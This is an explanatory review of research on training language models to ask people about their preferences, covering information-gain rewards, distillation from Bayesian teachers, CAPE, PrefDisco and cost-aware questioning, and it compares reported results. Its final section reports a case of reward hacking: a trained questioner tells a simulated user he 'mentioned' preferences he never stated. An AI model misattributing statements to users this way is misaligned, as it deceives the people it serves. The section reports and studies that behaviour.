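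However, much of the improvement did not require good questions. Another student, trained on a teacher that asked random questions, repeated itself so often that it asked only roughly two different questions per conversation, yet it still reached 0.21. No user in this task dislikes an attribute, so a film with high values on many attributes suits almost everyone. The teacher's starting belief, with eight equal weights, already had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true weights, where 1 means identical proportions. Ten questions raised it to 0.94. A solver that used equal weights would have been a much stronger baseline than the untrained model, but the paper doesn't report a score for one.

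### Which parts of the teacher matter

Li, Chang and Garcia changed one part of the training at a time. The table gives the results on films. "Actions only" means the student learned the questions and recommendations without the belief text. The 70B model's own score was measured on the training users, and the other scores were measured on the test users.

| Teacher | What the student copied | Teacher's rank | Student's rank | Student found the best film | Student's repeated questions |
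|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest EIG | Belief and actions | 0.071 | 0.100 | 34.5% | 30% |
| Random questions | Belief and actions | 0.090 | 0.208 | 17.6% | 80% |
| Most uncertain answer | Belief and actions | 0.062 | 0.208 | 19.4% | 59% |
| Highest EIG, near-exact belief | Belief and actions | 0.035 | 0.069 | 40.9% | 4% |
| Highest EIG | Actions only | 0.071 | 0.396 | 8.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Actions only | 0.409 | 0.433 | 5.2% | Under 1% |

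Choosing questions by EIG produced a much better student than choosing them at random, although the two teachers performed similarly. The student trained on random choices kept asking the same thing, probably because it always writes the most probable next question, which is a poor way to imitate a random choice. The uncertainty-based teacher did about as well as the EIG teacher, but its student also repeated most of its questions. On films, the main advantage of EIG was that it gave the student a pattern it could copy. The difference between the EIG and random teachers, 0.071 against 0.090, is a better estimate of the value of the questions themselves than the difference between their students.

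On the circuit puzzle, the questions clearly mattered more. Random questions often fail to reveal enough about the circuits, even if the student imitates its teacher perfectly. The random teacher solved 70% of the sets, and its action-only student solved 50%. The EIG teacher solved all of them, and its action-only student solved 92%.

Writing out the belief helped most on films, where it raised the share of users for whom the student found the best film from 8.5% to 34.5%. To find out why the action-only student did badly, Li, Chang and Garcia changed the questions and the recommendation separately. When they gave the student its teacher's questions and answers, it still found the best film for only 8.5% of users. When they used a Bayesian calculation to make the recommendation from the student's own conversation, the figure rose to 30.5%. The student had gathered useful answers but couldn't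 work out what they implied, like some models in earlier experiments that asked good questions but gave poor final answers.

The student seems to use the belief text when it recommends films, because it recommended the top film on its own written list 97.6% of the time. On the circuit puzzle, where the answers are parts of the solution, the text made almost no difference with the same teacher (92.0% without it and 92.7% with it).

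Llama 3.1 70B was a poor teacher. Li, Chang and Garcia limited it to valid moves, but it found the best film for only 7.8% of the training users and began 38% of conversations with the same pair. Its student solved no circuits. On films, its student was only 3.3 percentage points behind the action-only student of the Bayesian teacher, and the Bayesian calculation could find the best film from its conversations 33.0% of the time, slightly more than the 30.5% above. The 70B model's weakness on films was therefore mostly in its recommendations. It kept no explicit belief for its student to copy, so this comparison doesn't show what a student could learn from a language model that wrote out its reasoning.

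A more accurate belief helped on films but not on circuits. On films, tracking the weights with 200,000 samples instead of eight bell curves produced the best student, but took 54 seconds per conversation. On circuits, the action-only student of an exact Bayesian teacher solved 64% of the sets, compared with 92% for the approximate teacher's student. Each result comes from one training run, so some of these differences may not recur.

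### Rewarding the model with EIG

Reinforcement learning lets the model try its own questions and scores each one, whereas a student can only copy the conversations it has seen. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, with a method called ASIG. They trained 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models on 20 Questions, using 1,000 targets in 20 categories, such as fruit and rivers. A 72B model answered the questions.

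ASIG computes the EIG of each question in the same way as BED-LLM, with up to 15 hypotheses that the questioner itself writes. It then adds a score for the outcome of that question and the next two. Write *r* for the points each question earns, which are 5 for naming the target and −1 for anything else. The reward is

$$R=\mathrm{EIG}(q_t)+\frac{r_t+0.9\,r_{t+1}+0.81\,r_{t+2}}{2.71}$$

The EIG is at most 1 bit, while the outcome part ranges from −1 (if none of the three questions names the target) to about 1.8 (if the model names it at once). The reward therefore encourages guessing as well as informative questions. For the first half of training, Hartmann and colleagues used only the outcome part, because the untrained models rarely guessed.

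The table shows the share of games won on two categories that the training left out.

| Model and category | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

ASIG more than doubled the smaller model's success rate and ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. The larger model gained much less. The 7B model also started guessing earlier in the game, and Hartmann and colleagues did not test the two parts of the reward separately, so the improvement may come more from the points for guessing than from EIG.

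Kriz and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained a different small model, Gemma 4 E4B, using only the EIG part of ASIG. The model did no better than before training when it asked questions directly, though it improved substantially when it could reason before each question.

Their own method, AR-BED, differs from ASIG in two ways. First, it trains the reasoning that the model writes before a question as well as the question. Second, a program, rather than the model, keeps the belief during training. The belief covers a fixed list of 200 animals, and GPT-5 estimates how likely the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" would be for each animal. The reward is the EIG under this belief, so, as with a frozen scorer, training can't inflate it by changing the model's own predictions.

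AR-BED won more games than the untrained model in all four test categories (animals, plants, countries and celebrities). It beat BED-LLM and the EIG-only version of ASIG in most of them. Reasoning alone didn't explain these results, because it made the untrained model win fewer games. Training the model to ask directly, without reasoning, helped with animals but made it worse on plants.

The same study compares EIG with realised gain, which is a noisier reward because it depends on a single answer. The model won 43.3% of animal games when trained with EIG and 34.0% when trained with realised gain. EIG also did better on plants, where the model won 40.7% of games, and on countries. Realised gain did better on celebrities, at 23.3% compared with 17.3% for EIG. These results again come from single training runs.

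A drawback of training on a fixed list of possibilities is that the model is rewarded only for distinguishing between items on the list. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model on 100 mammals and then told it that the target could be any animal, it won 16.7% of games, compared with 41.3% after training on 100 varied animals. In a list of mammals, "Is it a mammal?" has an EIG of zero, so the model never learned to ask it. The mammal-trained model did worse than the other even when the target was a mammal. Similarly, a questioner trained only on simulated diners who eat meat would get no reward for asking whether a diner eats meat.

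Training can also make it practical to look further ahead. Kriz and colleagues built a puzzle in which 24 tests help to identify a disease, but only eight work in any given case. Another test reveals which eight work but gives no information about the disease. A model rewarded only for immediate EIG did not use this test and identified 30.2% of diseases after five tests. When the reward included the EIG of the following test, the model learned to use it first and identified 75.0%. In ordinary 20 Questions, the same change added only about 0.01 nats per question (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), so most of the benefit came from a puzzle designed to require planning.

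### A general skill or a habit for one task

Li, Chang and Garcia tested directly whether their students had learned a general skill. They trained a student on each pair of their three tasks and tested it on the remaining one. The tasks shared a format, so the students could make valid moves in the one they hadn't seen.

Training gave the students no useful skill on tasks they hadn't been trained on. The student trained on circuits and words found the best film for 2.8% of users, compared with 2.2% for the untrained model and 34.5% for the student trained on films. Training on films and words made the model worse at circuits. That student's questions were enough to identify the circuit in 4.7% of games, compared with 45.7% for the untrained model. The student often repeated itself and seemed to have carried over a preference for certain inputs that made no sense in the new task.

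Li, Chang and Garcia then tested whether training could teach a model the easier skill of recognising a good question. They trained student models on two tasks to rank eight candidate questions by expected information gain (EIG). On the third task, none of the students met the standard the researchers had set in advance.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their models recommended flights to simulated users over five rounds. In each round, the model saw three flights that differed in price, duration, stops and departure time, recommended one, and then learned which the user preferred. It had to infer the user's preferences from these choices.

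Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models to copy the recommendations of a teacher program that calculated the exact probability of each of 624 possible users. The training data included the many wrong recommendations the teacher made in the early rounds. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy after five rounds rose from 37%, barely above chance, to 76%, compared with 81% for the teacher and 61% for a version trained on perfect recommendations. The teacher's guesses were better training data because they reflected what the model could reasonably conclude so far, while perfect recommendations depended on knowledge it couldn't have yet.

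This ability did carry over to other products. The next table compares this result with the other transfer results. MediQ is a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient before someone chooses a diagnosis from four options.

| Study and training task | New task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, flights | Hotels | 37% | 66% |
| Qiu and colleagues, flights | Real products in a web shop | 54% | 73% |
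| Kriz and colleagues, guessing diseases | MediQ, other medical specialties | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| Hartmann and colleagues, 20 Questions, 7B model | MediQ | 46.7% | 47.6% |
| Hartmann and colleagues, 20 Questions, 14B model | MediQ | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| Li, Chang and Garcia, circuits and words | Films | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The tasks that Qiu and colleagues used have much more in common with each other than those of Li, Chang and Garcia. A hotel has different features from a flight, but in both tasks the model sees three options, recommends one and learns the user's choice, so the same method of updating beliefs works for both. Going from circuits to films, by contrast, changes the form of the questions, the meaning of the answers and the final calculation.

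A more important difference for preference elicitation is that the models in the flight study never asked anything, because the options in each round were random. The study therefore shows that models can learn a transferable way of interpreting choices, but it doesn't test whether the same is true of deciding what to ask.

The medical results do involve asking questions, but they are weak evidence. Hartmann and colleagues report gains that are too small to distinguish from chance if they used all of MediQ's roughly 1,400 cases. Kriz and colleagues had the same GPT-5 model choose the diagnosis in both conditions, so only the questions differed. They found a larger gain of 5.4 points, but on 92 cases that is only five more correct diagnoses. They also trained a separate model for this test, on games about diseases in dermatology, neurology and gastroenterology, instead of using the animal-trained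 model. The skill therefore transferred from one kind of medical questioning to another.

Together, the experiments suggest that models learn a procedure for one kind of exchange, and that this procedure transfers much better to a new subject than to a new format. Training a questioner to compare films may well help it compare hotels, but there is less reason to expect it to ask good open-ended questions about a dinner party. None of these studies trained on more than a few kinds of task, so broader training might still produce a more general skill.

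Qiu and colleagues also tested their models on choices by 500 real people. The fine-tuned models improved from round to round. The untrained ones did well from the start, since most people want similar things from a flight, such as a low price, but they did not improve. All the models were less accurate than with simulated users, because people often chose flights that conflicted with their stated preferences.

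A narrow procedure may be enough for a business that always asks about the same kind of product. The teacher's conversations take little effort to produce, and the trained student runs without a Bayesian program. But someone still has to write down the attributes and a probability model for the teacher, and the student, like OPEN, can't learn about a preference outside those attributes.

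## Learned questions against no questions and fixed questions

GATE did not compare asking questions with predicting from a population average, and STaR-GATE's win rates compare two models that both ask questions. Neither result shows whether a service that already has data on what its past users liked should ask a new user anything. The best evidence on this comes from a benchmark on which asking often made results worse, and from the later CAPE paper, which tested its own system on part of that benchmark.

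### When asking made responses worse

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 language models could find out how a person wants something explained. It used problems with known answers from ten existing tests of mathematics, logic, science, medicine and social understanding. The preferences concerned the explanation, such as how much jargon or reassurance it contained, so the correct answer was the same for everyone.

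Language models wrote 100 personas and a short preference profile for each of 10,000 pairings of a persona with a problem. Each pairing had 20 to 25 possible attributes, but only some mattered, and their weights added up to one. Simulated users answered questions briefly and volunteered no other information.

Each model worked under three conditions. It responded with no information about the user (the *generic* response), asked up to five questions before responding, or read the whole profile first (the *oracle* response). A language model graded how well each response matched each preference, and the weighted average gave the alignment score *S*. The researchers then placed the response written after asking on a scale between the other two:

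$$100\times\frac{S_{\text{asking}}-S_{\text{generic}}}{S_{\text{oracle}}-S_{\text{generic}}}$$

If the generic response scores 3.0 points, the oracle response 4.0 and the response after asking questions 2.8, the result is −20, which means this user would have been better off without the questions.

Of the 210 average scores (21 models on ten tests), 61 (29%) were negative. The abstract describes this as 29% of attempts, but each average covers about 1,000 pairings, so 29% isn't the share of individual users who got a worse response. The averages ranged from −50 for OpenAI's o3 on logic puzzles to 40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics. The scale exaggerates small changes when the full profile barely helps, which may explain some of the extremes. Five of the 21 models had positive averages on all ten tests, but no model came close to 100 on any test.

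One reason is that the models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. This is only part of the explanation, because when the researchers required two, four or eight questions, asking more improved alignment on social problems but reduced it on mathematics and science.

Tailoring the response also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems when they responded generically, 61.8% when they had the full profile, and 60.1% after asking questions. Two thirds of the loss therefore occurred without any conversation. Having to explain a solution in an unfamiliar way could evidently cause errors.

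The newest models in this test were from the generation of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models have similar trouble working out what shoppers want. In *Beyond expert users*, none of the models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recovered more than 54% of what the simulated user wanted. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked the user to confirm something they had already clearly stated.

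### How CAPE fills in a profile

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, observe that preferences are correlated. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so one answer can reveal something about preferences the system never asks about. Their system, CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), learns these correlations from complete profiles and then asks each new user five questions.

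The researchers used four of the PrefDisco tests: medical exam questions (MedQA), competition mathematics (AIME), everyday social situations (SocialIQA) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). Each had 100 problems, with 50 simulated users per problem, and a fifth of the problems were kept for testing. CAPE could ask about 15 *criteria* per problem, such as "humour" or "formal definitions", but a typical user cared about only two to four of them.

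Asking alone achieves little because the questions can miss what the user cares about. If a user cares about three of the 15 criteria, five questions chosen at random will cover one of them on average, and will miss all three about a quarter of the time.

The main version of CAPE uses linear regression, and works as follows:

1. Before meeting any new users, the program fits a separate regression for each criterion, which predicts a user's rating of it from their ratings of the other 14.
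2. For a new user, it picks a criterion and asks for a rating from 1 to 5. The user can also say that they have no strong preference.
3. It adds the answer to the inputs of the other regressions, which changes their predictions.
4. After five questions, it predicts the ratings for the criteria it did not ask about.
5. GPT-4.1, the solver, reads the completed profile and writes the response.

Each regression has two inputs for each of the 14 other criteria. The first is 1 if the user has answered the question about that criterion and 0 if not. The second is the user's rescaled rating, or 0 if there is no rating yet. Including a constant, each regression has 29 weights.

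As an invented example, suppose the rescaling turns a rating of 1 into 0 and a rating of 5 into 1. The regression for "formal definitions" might have a constant of 3, a weight of 1.5 for whether the user has rated conversational tone, and a weight of −3 for the rescaled rating. Before any questions, it predicts 3 for everyone. If the user rates conversational tone at 5, the prediction becomes 3 + 1.5 − 3 = 1.5. If they rate it at 1, the prediction becomes 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. Without the input that records whether the user has answered, the program could not distinguish a rating of 1 from no answer, because both would be entered as 0.

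Write *z* for the list of inputs, including the constant. The program has an average estimate μ<sub>c</sub> of the weights for criterion *c* and a table Σ<sub>c</sub> of its uncertainty about them, both learned from the training profiles. Its prediction for a new user is a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean}=\mu_c^{\top}z,\qquad \text{variance}=z^{\top}\Sigma_c z+\sigma^2$$

where σ² is the variation that the regression cannot explain. The program uses the variance to choose the next question. Under the *uncertainty* rule, it asks about the criterion with the least certain rating. Under the *information gain* rule, it asks the question that should most reduce the total variance of the other predictions. "Soft" versions of both rules pick at random but favour questions with high scores.

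Bose and colleagues also tested a mixture model, which sorts users into types and updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule, as in the example of the four types of eater. The regression did better than the mixture model on all four datasets. The regression is Bayesian in a more limited sense, because it learns its weights in advance and a new user's answers change only its inputs.

### A small gain over the population average

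The researchers report results as a *percentage of oracle*, the PrefDisco scale under another name. A generic response scores 0 and a response based on the true profile scores 100. In this study GPT-4.1 wrote the responses for every method, so the differences in score come from the profiles it received.

| Method | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting Llama 3.1 8B to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
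| CollabLLM | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

The abstract compares CAPE's average of 80.8% with 68.5% for reinforcement learning, but leaves out the population average, which scored 75.5% without asking any questions. CAPE beat the population average by 4 to 6 points on each dataset. Most of the improvement over a generic response therefore came from knowing what users in general want, and asking each user five questions added about 5 points.

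Reinforcement learning beat the population average only on AIME, by 1.9 points, which is less than the standard deviation across successive versions of the trained model (2.4). On CommonsenseQA it was 17 points worse. A service that switched from the population average to this questioner would have taken more of its users' time and usually given them worse responses.

On SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA, the reinforcement-learning model did worse after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. But on both datasets, the population average, which requires no questions, also beat the reinforcement-learning model's five-question result by a wide margin. CAPE's reported advantage of more than 15 to one in the number of questions therefore reflects what it knew beforehand at least as much as the quality of its questions.

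A new service has no data from past users to average. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) reports that a language model can partly make up for this. Before any questions were asked, a starting belief based on the model's estimates predicted people's choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed one. A starting belief fitted to population data still did better on some datasets, mainly because it better estimated the average person's trade-offs.

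### How much adaptive choice adds

Bose and colleagues removed CAPE's parts one at a time to find the source of its gain. Without the connections between criteria, results stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions the system asked. Answers then improved only the criteria they were about, most of which didn't matter to the user. *Whom to Query for What* (2026) found something similar in surveys. Filling in missing answers with a language model did not consistently help, but the paper's own method of passing information between similar respondents did.

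CAPE still closed 21% of the remaining gap to the oracle when it kept the connections but chose its five questions at random, compared with 24% when it chose them adaptively. It needed six random questions to do as well as it did with five adaptive ones.

If the gap is the one the population average leaves, about 25 points on average, the extra 3% is worth roughly 0.7 points. Randomly picked questions produced seven eighths of the already modest gain. Similarly, in the previous section, the film-recommendation teacher that asked random questions did nearly as well as the one that used EIG.

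The rule for choosing questions made little difference to the raw scores. On the judge's scale, where 5 is a perfect match, random choice scored 0.01 below the best adaptive rule on every dataset, and the standard deviation between trials was 0.01 to 0.04. On AIME, random choice scored 4.36, ahead of information gain (4.34) and uncertainty (4.33). Bose and colleagues conclude that inferring the unasked preferences matters far more than which question the system picks.

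The variance formula may be part of the reason. In the regression, σ² doesn't depend on which questions the user has answered. Only the uncertainty about the weights can change, and that mostly depends on how many training profiles had a similar pattern of answers. An answer can therefore reveal a lot about the user without reducing the variance, so the rules may be a poor way to identify useful questions. Adaptive choice might help more if the belief directly represented uncertainty about the user.

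### The questioner that became a questionnaire

Bose and colleagues also measured adaptivity, or how often a different answer changed the next question.

| Method | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 17% | 29% | 29% | 22% |
| CollabLLM | 28% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning | 21% | 0% | 28% | 22% |
| CAPE | 49% | 39% | 62% | 43% |

Reinforcement learning beat the population average on only one dataset, AIME. On that dataset, the trained 8-billion-parameter model asked everyone the same questions in the same order, so it was effectively a fixed questionnaire.

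In one medical example, the model asked eight users, who had different preferences, about hands-on checks, storytelling and error prevention, in that order. According to the paper, none of these topics matched any user's preferences, but its table includes an inspector who cared about preventing errors. The opening questions were wasted on the other seven. A violin maker said four times out of five that he had no strong preference, but the model continued with its list.

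Bose and colleagues attribute this to the reward, a single score at the end of each conversation. Because individual questions got no credit, the model settled on a sequence of questions that did acceptably on average. A second version, which wrote open-ended questions without a list of criteria, had the same problem and opened every conversation by asking how the user would like information presented.

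The size of the benefit may be another explanation. If better choices raise the score by only about 0.01 on the judge's scale, as they did with CAPE's inference, the improvement would be hard to detect with a training method that compares eight noisy conversations at a time. Adapting might help more when a model can't infer unasked preferences, but the response and the judge would still add a lot of noise to its reward.

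High adaptivity isn't evidence of good questions either. CollabLLM changed its next question more often than CAPE on AIME, but reached only 26% of the oracle's alignment because its questions stayed generic. The measure also counts changes that happen by chance. A program that picked the second question at random from the 14 remaining criteria would give two users different questions 93% of the time. On AIME and SocialIQA, CAPE used a soft rule with some randomness, so part of its adaptivity there may be due to chance. On the other two datasets it used rules without randomness, so its adaptivity of 49% and 43% is better evidence that it responds to answers.

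No group in the study answered a well-designed fixed questionnaire. The AIME model accidentally became a fixed questionnaire, but it lacked CAPE's inference. The missing comparison would be to ask everyone the five questions that are most informative on average and have CAPE infer the rest. Random questions scored within a point of adaptive ones, so a good fixed list would probably come at least as close.

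This omission is common. Su and colleagues compared the designs of related interview studies and noted that one, in which an AI interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, didn't compare the interview with a fixed one. Another compared an AI interview with a fixed questionnaire, but gave them to different people and left the follow-up questions out of the questionnaire. The difference in results could therefore have come from asking follow-ups at all, not from adapting them.

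### Whether the comparison was fair

Bose and colleagues state that CAPE, the population average and the reinforcement-learning model all received the same amount of supervision. All three learned from the same complete profiles, but CAPE received each user's rating of every criterion, while the reinforcement-learning model received the answers to its own five questions and one score at the end. The prompted model and CollabLLM had no training on these preferences, so their low scores don't show what a language model could learn from the same data.

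A more important difference is that CAPE and the population average gave the solver a prediction for every criterion, while the language-model questioner was prompted to list only preferences for which the conversation provided evidence. The solver was instructed to use neutral defaults for the rest. When a user had no strong preference on four of the five questions, the solver therefore received almost no information about that user's preferences. This probably explains much of the 45- to 54-point gap between prompting and the population average. An obvious fix would be to start from the population average and replace individual entries with the answers a language model collects, but the study didn't test this.

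The choice of criteria also made fixed questions less useful. Before the experiment, Bose and colleagues removed any criterion that appeared in at least 10% of the problems, to focus on problem-specific preferences. A general questionnaire would cover the common criteria they removed. They found that reinforcement learning did worst on the two datasets where criteria overlapped least between problems.

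CAPE has its advantage despite having only about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion for the language models, which could also read a description of each criterion. But unlike them, it depends on a list of criteria. Someone has to write the criteria and collect complete profiles that rate them, and the regression for a criterion is useful for a new problem only if that criterion appeared in the training problems. CAPE also never has to interpret a free-form reply. Its results support learning how preferences relate to each other when such data exist, but they don't show whether the same approach would work in an ordinary conversation.

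### Does reinforcement learning need exponentially many conversations?

Bose and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for these results. They argue that reinforcement learning needs a number of conversations that grows exponentially with the number of questions, while the number of profiles CAPE needs does not depend on the number of questions.

The argument begins by counting. With *C* criteria and *T* questions, the possible sequences number

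$$C(C-1)\cdots(C-T+1)$$

With 15 criteria, there are 360,360 possible sequences of five questions that each ask about a different criterion. If each question has five possible answers, there are up to (15 × 5)⁵, or about 2.4 billion, possible conversations. According to the paper, a model that learns only from a final score must explore a large part of this space.

To support this, it cites a *lower bound*, a proof that no learning method can always succeed with fewer attempts. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved that in the worst case the number of attempts must be at least proportional to

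$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where *H* is the number of steps, *S* the number of situations and *A* the number of actions. The learner must come within ε of the best possible result, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Nothing in this formula is exponential. It becomes exponential only if *S* is the number of possible conversations, with every one counted as a new situation.

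The proof uses problems designed to be hard. The learner moves down a branching tree to one of many end points. At only one of them, a particular action at a particular moment slightly raises the chance of a reward, and experience elsewhere gives no clue about where this is. Conversations about preferences have much more structure. If people who dislike a casual tone usually want formal definitions, a language model can use that pattern in conversations it has never seen, whichever question came first. The bound therefore doesn't show that such a model needs billions of attempts.

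Gabillon, Kveton and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Submodular Maximization in Bandit Setting*, give a counterexample to the general claim that learning to ask by trial and error takes exponentially many attempts. Their program learned which film genres to ask users about, starting with no information about how popular each genre was and updating its estimates after each conversation. They proved that its total loss, compared with a program given the popularity of each genre from the start, grows only logarithmically with the number of conversations and polynomially with the number of genres and questions. In tests on MovieLens, it learned a useful way of asking within a few hundred conversations.

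This result also depends on assumptions. Gabillon and colleagues treat a user's answers about different genres as independent, while CAPE starts from the opposite assumption. Their program can also calculate the benefit of learning that a user likes a genre. Most importantly, it learns from every answer instead of waiting for a final score. The counterexample therefore undermines the exponential claim but supports CAPE's practical advice to use the answers as training data.

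Reinforcement learning can score questions before a conversation ends. Li, Wu and Meng reward each question for the information in the reply. Hartmann and colleagues start each practice run partway through a game and score only the next three questions, so training never has to trace a result back through a long conversation.

The two estimates also rest on different assumptions. CAPE's estimate holds if a linear or mixture model describes people's preferences well, while the estimate for reinforcement learning assumes no such structure and includes an unspecified term for the complexity of the questioner. CAPE's estimate also covers only the number of profiles needed to learn the weights, not the number needed to ask good questions. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that a cleaner test would give a reinforcement-learning model CAPE's own regressions and a reward after each question. Until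 someone runs that test, the experiments show that one questioner trained with a final score did badly, but they don't establish that reinforcement learning has to do badly.

### Putting a price on each question

CAPE's scores don't account for the user's time, so asking five questions can only help a method's score. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty for every question. It studies web agents that book travel, shop and arrange meetings for the same person over many tasks, so an answer can be useful more than once.

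In their example, asking which seat someone prefers costs 0.15 and improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking will never ask. Over four flights, the answer is worth 0.20, which more than covers the cost. The value of asking about a preference *m* is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \Delta U(\tau_k;m)\Big]-C(m)$$

where ΔU is the improvement on each future task τ<sub>k</sub> and *C* is the cost of asking, including a charge for disclosing sensitive information. If every relevant task gains the same amount, the question pays when the expected number of such tasks exceeds the cost divided by the gain. For the seat, that means more than three flights.

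Active Preference Acquisition (APA) estimates how much an answer would improve results on a set of sample tasks and how often similar tasks will come up. It was tested in a simulation with 180 test users, each with 27 attributes, about half of them initially hidden from the agent. Each user had ten tasks worth up to 1 point each. The table shows the total task score and the *net utility*, which is that score minus costs.

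| How the agent decides what to ask | Questions per user | Task score | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Asks everything it may | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Asks what a language model considers most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.080 | 5.631 |
| Asks at random, spending no more than APA | 3.7 | 6.585 | 6.234 |
| Asks only if the current task justifies it | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
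| APA | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Knows the answers and future tasks in advance | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 |

Three of the questioning methods did worse than asking nothing. Qwen3-8B, the language model that ranked the questions in the third row, asked about every irrelevant attribute it could, such as the user's favourite colour. The last row is an ideal that no real agent could reach, but it shows that about two well-chosen questions can achieve the same task score as more than 13.

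APA beat asking nothing by 0.466 points. It also beat the agent that considered only the current task by 0.091, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06). The choice of questions mattered far more here than in CAPE. With a similar budget, random questions gained 0.296 points on the tasks, compared with 0.820 for APA. One likely reason is that most of these attributes are useful only for particular tasks, and an answer about one reveals little about the others. In CAPE, an answer to almost any question helps to predict the rest of the profile.

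These rankings depend on the penalties the researchers chose for asking questions. From their figures, asking everything would do as well as asking nothing if the penalties were about 42% as large, and asking random questions would do so at about 84%. APA's questions would still be worthwhile at more than twice the penalties. A user who doesn't mind a long form may therefore be right to fill one in. *VISTA* (2026) avoids setting a penalty by stopping when the best remaining question would provide less than a certain fraction of the information that the best question offered at the start. This limits the number of questions but doesn't show whether any of them was worth the user's time.

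Asking questions is more useful when the agent works for someone longer. With one task, APA did no better than an agent that considered only the current task, but over 20 tasks it scored 0.175 points higher. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the preferences worth asking about were worth it only because they would be used repeatedly. The agent that considered one task at a time asked about 5% of these, APA about 80%, and the ideal agent about 45%. APA therefore asked too many questions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues found that when they removed costs from its calculation, it asked 79% more and its net utility fell to 6.498.

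Personalised forecasts of the user's future tasks did not measurably improve net utility, which was 6.755 with them and 6.760 when the researchers assumed that all 16 kinds of task were equally likely for everyone. A short fixed form covering the attributes that affect the most tasks might therefore have done nearly as well as APA, but the study didn't include one.

It also lacked a baseline that used population averages. The agent that asked nothing treated the possible values of each unknown attribute as roughly equally likely, and no method learned from the separate group of training users. If most real travellers prefer aisle seats, an agent with this information would choose better without asking, and the answer to the seat question would improve its choices less than the simulation suggests.

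## Simulated respondents and real people

Nearly all the trained questioners described so far learned from conversations in which a program, usually a language model, played the user. Most of their tests also used simulated users. How well the results apply to real people depends on how closely the simulated users resemble them.

### Why researchers simulate users

One reason is cost. One round of STaR-GATE takes 125,000 conversations, ten for each of 12,500 pairs of a request and a persona. In their study of CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues paid people $10 per conversation, and the conversations lasted 28 minutes on average. Even at a tenth of that price, a round would cost $125,000.

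Reinforcement learning also compares many attempts at the same request. Pranav M R and colleagues, for example, compared 32 conversations about each image. A real person would remember the earlier conversations and answer differently in the later ones. Computing the reward also requires knowing the right answers. Researchers can count recovered details when they have hidden those details themselves, but nobody has a complete list of what a real person wants.

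Having a language model play the user by acting out a preference profile assumes that the profile covers everything relevant and stays the same throughout the conversation. It also assumes that the user's answers match the profile and that the user will answer as many questions as the questioning model asks.

Pranav M R and colleagues relaxed the last assumption. They trained a second model with simulated users who could stop early. If the model may ask up to *B* questions, the chance that the user answers at most *b* of them is

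$$\Pr(p\le b)=\left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

With a limit of eight questions, an impatient simulated user answers 5.3 on average. Training with impatient users did not help, even when the test users were also impatient. In that test, the model trained with them recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained with patient users. The reward counted every detail equally, so it gave little incentive to ask about the most important ones first. The simulated users may also have been too patient. In the same paper's study with people, participants could answer up to 15 questions but stopped after about three on average with the trained model.

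Researchers can also fine-tune a simulated respondent to answer unusually well, which they can't do with real users. Montazeralghaem and colleagues fine-tuned the model that simulated film viewers, and it then answered more effectively than the much larger Gemini model. Their trained questioner also beat the untrained one when Gemini was the respondent, so its advantage didn't depend on the fine-tuned respondent.

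### A respondent that goes along with anything

Bose and colleagues trained one version of their reinforcement-learning questioner with a cooperative respondent, which added a sentence or two of explanation to each answer. They print a conversation between this version and the simulated violin maker from the medical example, who wants symptoms grouped into recognisable patterns and likes to take in information at his own pace.

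The questioner tells the simulated violin maker that he "mentioned" a preference about "social learning energy" before he has said anything about himself. All five of its questions attribute something to him that he never said, including a liking for auditory repetition and knowledge of complications from blood transfusions. He never objects, and the questioner never finds out what he wants. He says he has no strong preference or leaves the decision to the model, and once he describes his basic understanding of medical diagnosis.

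Bose and colleagues call this reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend. They therefore used a passive respondent, which answers briefly and volunteers nothing, in their main experiment. They also argue that real users say little unless a system prompts them.

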